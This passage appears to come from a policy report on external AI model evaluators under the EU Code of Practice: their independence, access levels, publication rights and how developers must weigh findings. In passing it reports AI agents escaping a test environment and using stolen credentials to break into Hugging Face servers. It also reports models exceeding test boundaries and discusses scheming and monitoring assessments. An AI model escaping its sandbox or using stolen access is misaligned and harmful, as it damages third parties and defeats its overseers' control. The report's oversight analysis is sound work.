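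Donors can be generous, however. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving: $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. Epoch AI mainly does research and benchmarking, so its income is only a rough guide to what evaluators can raise. The grants also show how much a non-profit can come to rely on a single donor, which the Code has no rule about.

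Commercial firms have more staff, and they often do other business with the same clients. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would carry out embedded evaluations of its models. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

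Taxpayers fund government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Public and private work also overlap. *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, from the commercial firm Scale AI, describes an arrangement in which the firm and the American institute jointly develop tests that developers can choose to have Scale run on their models.

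### Hard cases

The definition of independence clearly excludes a developer's own subsidiary and includes a university laboratory that has never dealt with the developer, but it is harder to apply to most evaluators, who fall somewhere between the two.

**Free computing credits.** Credits for testing the company's model cannot count against the evaluator's independence, because the Code requires the company to provide adequate computing resources. Credits for the evaluator's other research are more of a problem. METR disclosed, in a report that NPR quotes, that its free access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Whether such credits make an evaluator financially dependent depends on what would happen if they stopped. An evaluator that gets credits from five developers could probably continue its research without one of them. If a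 single developer supplied nearly all of an evaluator's computing power for research, the evaluator would be financially dependent even if it received no money.

The Code sets no maximum share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer. If a firm has an annual income of €4 million, costs of €3.6 million, and one developer that pays it €2 million, losing that client would leave it €1.6 million short, and it would have to dismiss staff or close. This is financial dependence on any ordinary reading. If the developer paid only €200,000, the firm could lose the contract and still cover its costs. The difficult cases are between these two. A firm with large savings might also survive a bad year, so the share of income alone is not enough to determine whether it is financially dependent.

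Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to need Anthropic's fees to survive, so it probably passes the test of financial independence. But if it earns money by promoting Anthropic's tools, it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation. The Code can address this only by requiring a suitable conflict-of-interest policy, which might keep the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the consulting business.

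An employee who left the developer last month no longer draws a salary or takes instructions from it, and the Code sets no waiting period. But if they still own shares in the developer that make up most of their savings, a finding that delays a major release could cost them a lot of money. They should sell the shares or stay off the evaluation. Old friendships are harder to regulate. METR, for example, disclosed that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

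A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, though it would be simple. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. It seems more workable to require disclosure and to bar people who recently left a company from leading an evaluation of it. The AI Office has raised cooling-off periods as a possible safeguard for embedded evaluators.

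A government institute that evaluates a company's models under a voluntary agreement does not need the company's money, and the company does not manage it. It does need the company's cooperation, since the company could end the agreement and withhold its next model. But operational dependence is most sensibly read as concerning the evaluator's ability to function as an organisation, and a government institute can turn to other models and other work. A reading that also covered needing permission to test an unreleased model would disqualify every outside evaluator.

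However, a government may have its own reasons to favour a company. The UK department that houses the AI Security Institute also houses Sovereign AI, a fund that invests in AI companies. The fund's chair, James Wise, said in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* that the fund can ask the institute for its views on companies. If the fund bought shares in a developer that the institute was evaluating, the institute would still not depend on the developer, but its parent department would gain from a favourable result.

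Suppose a foundation pays most of an evaluator's costs, and the foundation's founder owns a large stake in a competitor of the company being evaluated. The evaluator still meets the Code's definition of independence, which covers only dependence on the company itself. But the evaluator might be too harsh, or confidential information might reach the competitor. The company can protect itself by choosing another evaluator or by relying on the evaluator's duty of confidentiality.

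If the founder's stake is instead in the developer under evaluation, the developer would have less reason to object, and the definition might still not apply, because a shareholder is not a subsidiary and is not normally an associate. The AI Office's broader test of financial influence deals with this case better. A literal reading of the Code could accept an evaluator that depends on money from one of the developer's largest investors, which would defeat the Code's purpose.

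### Private evaluators, public evaluators or a mix

Supporters of private evaluators first point to the weakness of self-assessment. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves. She argued that third parties can offer more depth, breadth and independence. A range of private evaluators also lets a developer choose a specialist for each risk. A biosecurity laboratory can test whether a model helps users with pathogens, and a security firm can test its hacking abilities, without waiting for a government to hire the right people.

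The main reply is that private evaluators have little bargaining power, because they need developers to give them access, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's methods can invite another next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal duty would help evaluators as a group, since developers could no longer do without them, but it would help any single firm less as long as the developer could still choose among them.

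Public evaluators do not depend on the developer for future contracts. They can also use classified information, which is valuable for nuclear and biological risks, where officials may be unable to share details with a private laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit for this work. The chairs of the safety chapter credited the institute with hiring leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their statement on the final Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they attributed this to active head-hunting, faster recruitment and pay well above the usual government level.

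The AI Office has found hiring harder. Transformer's *The EU is struggling to hire the people it needs* reported in 2025 that the office's job advertisements offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and candidates had to be EU citizens. The chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without growth on roughly that scale, the office could not take over routine evaluation of every frontier model, even if the law gave it the task. Public evaluators also answer to ministers, who may want to attract AI companies or invest in them.

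These difficulties make combining the two appealing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers evaluations developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by AI companies. It recommends a market with public support, including accreditation of evaluators, clear guidelines and help connecting evaluators with developers. Some of this support already exists. The AI Office pays METR for technical help, and the UK AI Security Institute has described joint guidance from government institutes on how third-party evaluators can choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full capabilities and make results comparable.

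In the United States, Fathom promotes a more formal version, in which governments authorise private "independent verification organisations" to check AI companies. Supporters of this approach are still working out the practical details. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a simulation exercise on how regulators, developers and verifiers would work together and what would happen if something went wrong.

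A mixed system has its own weaknesses. Accreditation requires public staff who understand the work well enough to judge it, so it reduces the hiring problem but does not remove it. If an accredited evaluator misses a serious danger, the evaluator, the developer and the accrediting body can each blame the others. Accreditation alone also lets the developer choose the most lenient evaluator on the list.

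A mix is still the most realistic option for the EU, because neither the AI Office nor the existing private field is large enough to do all the work. The mix would work much better if developers no longer chose and paid their own evaluators. They could pay into a common fund, for instance, and the AI Office could assign a qualified evaluator to each model. The Code does not provide for this. For now, the independence of the testing firm in the hospital example depends on its contract, its other income and its willingness to deliver bad news to the company that hired it.

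## What evaluators may see, and what they may publish

A company that has signed the Code of Practice must give outside evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time to test its model properly, but the Code does not specify how much is enough. Once the model is on the market, the company must also let some evaluators use it for free and publish their findings, usually after a delay of no more than 30 business days. Some developers have promised to go further and let outsiders work inside the company. The first such arrangements at OpenAI are narrower than those its chief executive announced.

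### Why access limits what a finding is worth

Suppose the testing firm in the hospital example can use the new model only as an ordinary customer would. It asks for help breaking into a hospital's network, and the model refuses. The firm cannot tell whether the model is unable to help, is able but trained to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. The risk is low if the model lacks the ability, but if only a filter prevents the attack, the risk depends on how easily someone can get around it.

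To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. The evaluator also needs the normal version to test whether the safeguards work. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can also show whether it could have given the right answer but withheld it.

Evaluators also need enough attempts to detect rare failures. Suppose the normal version gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts. A firm limited to 100 attempts has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of seeing this happen. It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. After release, a million attempts by users would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. Evaluators can estimate rare responses from far fewer attempts if they can see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to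 produce each possible next piece of text.

A report that a firm found nothing means little unless readers know what the firm could see. Access matters less when the firm does find a problem, because a firm that obtained working attack instructions through the public interface has shown that a customer could do the same. More time still helps the firm rule out a fluke or an error in its test.

### What the Code requires

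Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's text, the company must give its evaluation teams:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), training data, test sets and past evaluation results
- enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs, and engineering support to catch bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is
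- adequate time, with at least 20 business days as the Code's example

The company must also consider the security risks of this access and protect the model accordingly. Outsiders who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. A helpful-only model could assist a real attack if an evaluator misused it or somebody stole an evaluator's login. Evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

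Testing with fewer safeguards can go wrong even when everyone is honest. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the boundaries of cyber tests. Some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure what a model can do. Such incidents are a good reason to require secure test environments, but a company could also use security as an excuse to keep evaluators away from anything embarrassing. The Code has no procedure for settling disputes between companies and evaluators about access.

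### How much access is "appropriate"

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, who propose three access levels. Each level adds to the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can send it questions and read its answers and chain of thought, including for helpful-only versions and with filters off | System prompt, main topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
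| AL2 | Can also train it further on their own data and see log-probabilities | Settings, connected tools, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Can also inspect and change its internal calculations and examine its filters directly | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the evaluation or where tools exist to protect the company's secrets.

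The paper connects these levels to the Code, under which an "appropriate" measure can be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In the paper's reading, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes AL1 the minimum. Part of its argument rests on Measure 3.5, the Code's rule on monitoring after release. A signatory must give outsiders the version with the fewest safeguards after release, so it can probably do so before release at similar cost and risk. This is persuasive, although a leak before release could also reveal an unannounced product.

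Companies often provided less than AL1. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no case of outsiders testing a closed model with full access to its internals. In one evaluation, METR did not receive OpenAI's internal test results, only a statement that they did not contradict METR's findings.

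Some evaluators had better access. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and of their known weaknesses. OpenAI had also let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data, which is part of AL2.

The evidence comes from public reports, so it may miss more generous confidential arrangements, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's reading of the Code is only an interpretation, and the levels have no official status. Still, a one-week evaluation of a major new model is hard to defend as adequate when the Code's own example is 20 business days.

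### What an auditor could conclude

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, start from the conclusions that people want to draw and work back to the access an auditor would need. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to audits of a whole company as well as its models. The third column below applies them to the hospital example:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
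|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, use of several model versions, some internal information | "We found no evidence that this model reliably helps with attacks on hospital networks" | Hidden abilities, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, partial access to model internals, internal records, staff interviews | "We repeated a sample of the company's cyber tests, and it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
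| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access, authority to examine anything | "The company very probably handles such weaknesses properly across all its models" | Sophisticated deception, weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | "The company has not deceived us about anything important" | Very little in principle, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit |

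An auditor at AAL-1 mostly takes the company's word for how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and also checks that the model being examined is the one the company sells. Without that check, a company could have one version tested and release another.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Many of these researchers work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in a larger market, but their distinction between the levels is still useful. The model evaluations that the Code requires would usually support a conclusion at about AAL-1. A company that advertises its model as "independently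 tested" on that basis has not shown that outsiders checked how it makes its safety decisions.

### Access and publication after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release. As part of this, they must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. Signatories can provide this access through a programming interface, on their premises or on their own hardware. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

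The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings, provided that the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
2. They do not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
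3. They do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety or security.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly.

The fifth condition could let a company use its own procedure to stop evaluators from publishing, so the Code bars the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

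If the company learned of the hospital weakness on Monday 2 November 2026, the normal limit would end on Monday 14 December, ignoring public holidays. If it released the model on 16 November, the public could use it for four weeks before hearing about the weakness. The company might ask for longer if the method still worked and attackers could copy it from the report. That would be a good reason to withhold the instructions, but a weaker reason to hide that a serious weakness exists. The Code does not cap the longer delay or appoint anyone outside the company to approve it.

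These protections have two other limits. They are part of the rules on monitoring after release, so an evaluator that tests a model before launch cannot safely assume they apply and should write the same rights into its contract. Suing an evaluator or blocking its account would clearly be retaliation, but never inviting it back is much harder to challenge.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

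In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

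Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined internal records at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were given two days at first and then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called their work "not exactly a complete study".

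METR's funding policy would not have allowed OpenAI to pay for the work. METR published a detailed report in late August. The investigation shows that outsiders can uncover important facts about an incident in a short time and make them public. But OpenAI decided whether to invite them and how long they could stay. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it does not require them to let outside evaluators investigate those incidents.

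METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had to work under escort and use OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, which they had done in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

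### The pledges and proposals for embedded evaluation

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises. They covered investigations of critical incidents and evaluations both during training and after release, possibly lasting weeks or months. But they made access proportionate to legal, security and intellectual property constraints, which allowed OpenAI to give evaluators less access than employees have.

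The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set a higher standard. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customer data, as well as one-to-one conversations with staff and a direct line to the company's board. The company could redact their reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.

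The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic would probably fail this test because the firm does other work with Anthropic. The letter also calls for evaluators' funding to continue after an unflattering report, which would help with the problem Measure 3.5 leaves open.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. It proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. This gives both sides a clear task, and a refuted claim is hard for the developer to explain away. However, a developer can avoid making the claims it is least sure about, so evaluators need some influence over which claims are included. GovAI, a research organisation, has also published a white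 paper on embedded assessments.

The AI Office cited GovAI's paper and the forum's letter as examples when it called for expert proposals on 27 November 2026. The European Commission defines embedded evaluation in the call as employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, which is close to what Altman promised. Besides the questions about qualifications covered earlier, the office asks:

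- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and receive advance notice of new training methods
- whether evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term
- how evaluators could widen the scope of their work once it has begun, and who would resolve disputes about this
- what evaluators may publish, including about access that the company refused
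- when a company may redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should explain how redactions affect its conclusions

The AI Office will discuss the proposals at an online workshop in January 2027. The call does not require companies to accept embedded evaluators. But the Code often measures companies against the state of the art, so any view the office forms of good embedded evaluation could later influence what signatories have to do.

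### What OpenAI has put in place

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Six Apollo researchers will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about whether models try to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still needs agreement on its scope.
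- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for unwanted behaviour. The first stage lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

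The Apollo agreement has the clearest rules on publication. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

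These terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, which did not let evaluators disclose redactions on their own. They still leave OpenAI a lot of control over the evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

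Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized these restrictions in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet.

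OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The access goes well beyond a public interface, and Apollo's four months are much longer than the week some earlier evaluators had.

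Even so, the agreements do not give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore answer its assigned question well and never learn that the company had ignored an earlier warning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

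Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

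Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's call to keep models monitorable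 and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Both accounts therefore include contact with outside evaluators. They differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this was the real reason for dismissing them. Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they received no written reasons. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It did not, and METR was among the four assessors in November.

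The dismissals could still make evaluations worse. If employees do not know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, so it should tell staff in writing what they may share. The non-retaliation rule in Measure 3.5 would not have helped the three researchers, because it protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

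### Going directly to the AI Office

An outside evaluator can report a finding to the AI Office. The AI Act does not require the developer's permission, and the office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers. But under the Act, only downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on top of a general-purpose model, have the right to lodge a formal complaint about the model. An evaluator can supply information but cannot require the office to act on it or the Commission to use its right of access to the model.

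The evaluator's contract may also forbid it to share confidential information, but whistleblower law can protect its staff if they report infringements of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, extends the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to such reports. The directive protects employees, self-employed people and those who work for contractors. It covers information they acquire through their work, including information about another organisation they deal with.

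Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the law. They can report to EU bodies or national authorities without first reporting to the company. Whistleblowers who meet the conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The protection against retaliation also extends to the organisation they work for, and covers the early cancellation of a contract.

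However, the law protects reports about breaches, and a dangerous model is not always evidence of one. If the testing firm tells the company about the hospital weakness and the company promptly fixes it, there may be nothing unlawful to report. An employee of the testing firm would have a much stronger case that the company had breached Article 55 if the company ignored the warning and released the model unchanged.

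The directive also may not protect people who work outside the EU, because it works through the national laws of member states. METR is based in California and Apollo in London. If an employee in either place reports to the AI Office, a local court may apply local employment and contract law instead. The same is probably true of a developer's staff in San Francisco. The Code lists not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but this gives a dismissed worker no obvious claim in court.

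Someone who confides in an outside evaluator is in an even weaker position. The directive protects reports through a company's internal channels, reports to authorities and, under stricter conditions, public disclosure. A private conversation with an evaluator does not clearly fit any of these. An OpenAI employee in Europe who suspected a breach of the AI Act would therefore have clearer legal protection for telling the AI Office than for telling METR.

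The chairs of the Code's safety chapter saw some of these gaps and, in their statement on the final text, recommended that the AI Office's whistleblower channel give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response. The directive requires national authorities to give feedback, normally within three months, but does not impose that deadline on the Commission. Even three months would be too long for a firm that has found a serious weakness two weeks before a launch.

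## What the developer must do with the findings

Under the Code of Practice, a company must take an outside evaluator's results into account when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It may release the model only if they are, and it must explain its decision to the AI Office. The Code does not require the company to answer each of the evaluator's recommendations.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 18 January 2027. Without safeguards, the model could give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Under the company's Framework, such a model is acceptable only if its safeguards fail in fewer than 5% of attempts by skilled testers. In the company's own tests, they failed in 2 of 100 attempts. On 4 January, an outside biosecurity laboratory reports that they failed in 30 of 100. The laboratory recommends that the company retrain the filter that screens the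 model's answers, limit detailed biology answers to vetted researchers, and postpone the release until someone has repeated the test.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text requires the company to set criteria for judging each systemic risk. For the four risks that every signatory must examine, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The Framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires.

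METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) places a model in its sample tier for cyber offence when the model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before release, the framework's imaginary developer must verify the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

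When the company applies its criteria, it must consider at least the information from its risk analysis. Outside evaluations are part of that analysis, so the 30 failures the laboratory found count as evidence even if the company dislikes the laboratory's methods.

The company must also add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do and people who find ways around the safeguards. The gap between 2 failures and 30 suggests that the company's own testers missed something. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since 30 failures in 100 attempts point to a true failure rate of roughly 22% to 40% under the laboratory's test conditions. The model fails the company's own 5% limit unless the company can show that the laboratory's test was badly flawed.

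If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to make it acceptable before proceeding. The company must hold the model back or restrict access as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. This rule covers development and use as well as release, so the company may have to limit what its own staff do with the model.

Suppose the company retrains the filter, and the safeguards now fail in 3 of 100 attempts. The true failure rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%, so the test is too small to show that the rate is below the limit. If they fail in 8 of 400 attempts, the range narrows to about 1% to 4%, which is below the limit. A company in a hurry could easily stop after the smaller test because the result looks like a pass.

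It is less clear who must do the retest. Measure 4.2 requires another round of risk analysis, which normally includes outside evaluators, but the company may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The company could argue that the laboratory has already measured the model's knowledge of biology and that its own staff can test the new filter. The better reading is that outsiders should test the new filter, because they previously tested safeguards the company has since replaced.

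The company also sets the 5% limit itself, and the Code prescribes no figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, which makes it hard for an evaluator to show that a model has exceeded them. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

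### What the company must tell the AI Office

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. The description must cover "whether and how" input from independent external evaluators informed the decision.

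A company could satisfy the wording of this requirement by answering that the input did not inform its decision, but Measure 7.3 separately requires it to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, along with the limitations of the safeguards. A Model Report that gave the company's 2 failures and omitted the laboratory's 30 would breach the Code.

Under Measure 7.4, the company must also attach any available report from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators still decide whether to publish it. Attaching a report does not mean endorsing it, so the company can dispute the evaluators' findings in the same document it sends to the AI Office.

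The word "available" leaves a gap because there may be no report to attach if the laboratory gives its results only in a meeting. The AI Office will then read the company's account of the 30 failures instead of the laboratory's. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring a written report in its contract.

The AI Office may also see the laboratory's report late. The full Model Report is normally due on the day of release, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver it up to 15 business days later, which is 8 February in the example. The company must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office would therefore soon learn how the company had treated the laboratory's input, but might wait three weeks for the laboratory's own account.

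### When a finding arrives after release

Suppose instead that the company releases the model on time and the laboratory discovers the weakness on 1 March. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for the release "has been materially undermined". If the company had listed a failure rate above 5% as a condition that would end its justification, the finding clearly requires an update. If not, the finding may still require one if it shows that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

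An update requires a new full risk assessment and a log of what changed and why. The company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days. The company must then give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A company could take weeks to approve an update and still meet this deadline.

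The regular six-monthly update for the most capable models would be due by 18 July, but waiting that long with a known weakness in biological safeguards would be very hard to call reasonable. Measure 4.2 still applies in the meantime, so the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

The finding may also reveal a problem with the Framework. Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. If the assessment shows, for example, that the safety team skipped a required test to meet the launch date, the company must record this and the reason for it. It must also make a remediation plan if it could happen again.

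The remediation plan is the closest thing in the Code to a required corrective action plan, but it deals with failures to follow the Framework, so a company that fully followed a weak Framework may not need one. The company must send the AI Office any updated version of the Framework, but the notification rule does not mention the assessment or the remediation plan. The AI Office can ask for the company's records of key decisions, but it would first need to know that there is something to ask about.

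### Where the company may disagree

Evaluators can be wrong, and the Code allows a company to dispute their findings. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to show that test results are informative outside the settings of the test. The company might argue that the laboratory's testers were virologists who spent days on each attempt, while its risk scenario concerns novices.

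This argument has limits because Appendix 3.2 requires tests to at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If those people include a trained biologist, expert testers are appropriate. A determined attacker with several months might also find the weakness that the laboratory found in two weeks.

The company can also accept the finding but reject the proposed remedy. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them, such as filters, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The company can choose among them as long as its safeguards are robust enough.

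| The company's response | Does it comply with the Code? |
|---|---|
| It retrains the filter, passes a thorough retest, and never answers the recommendation to vet researchers | Yes, if the Model Report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable |
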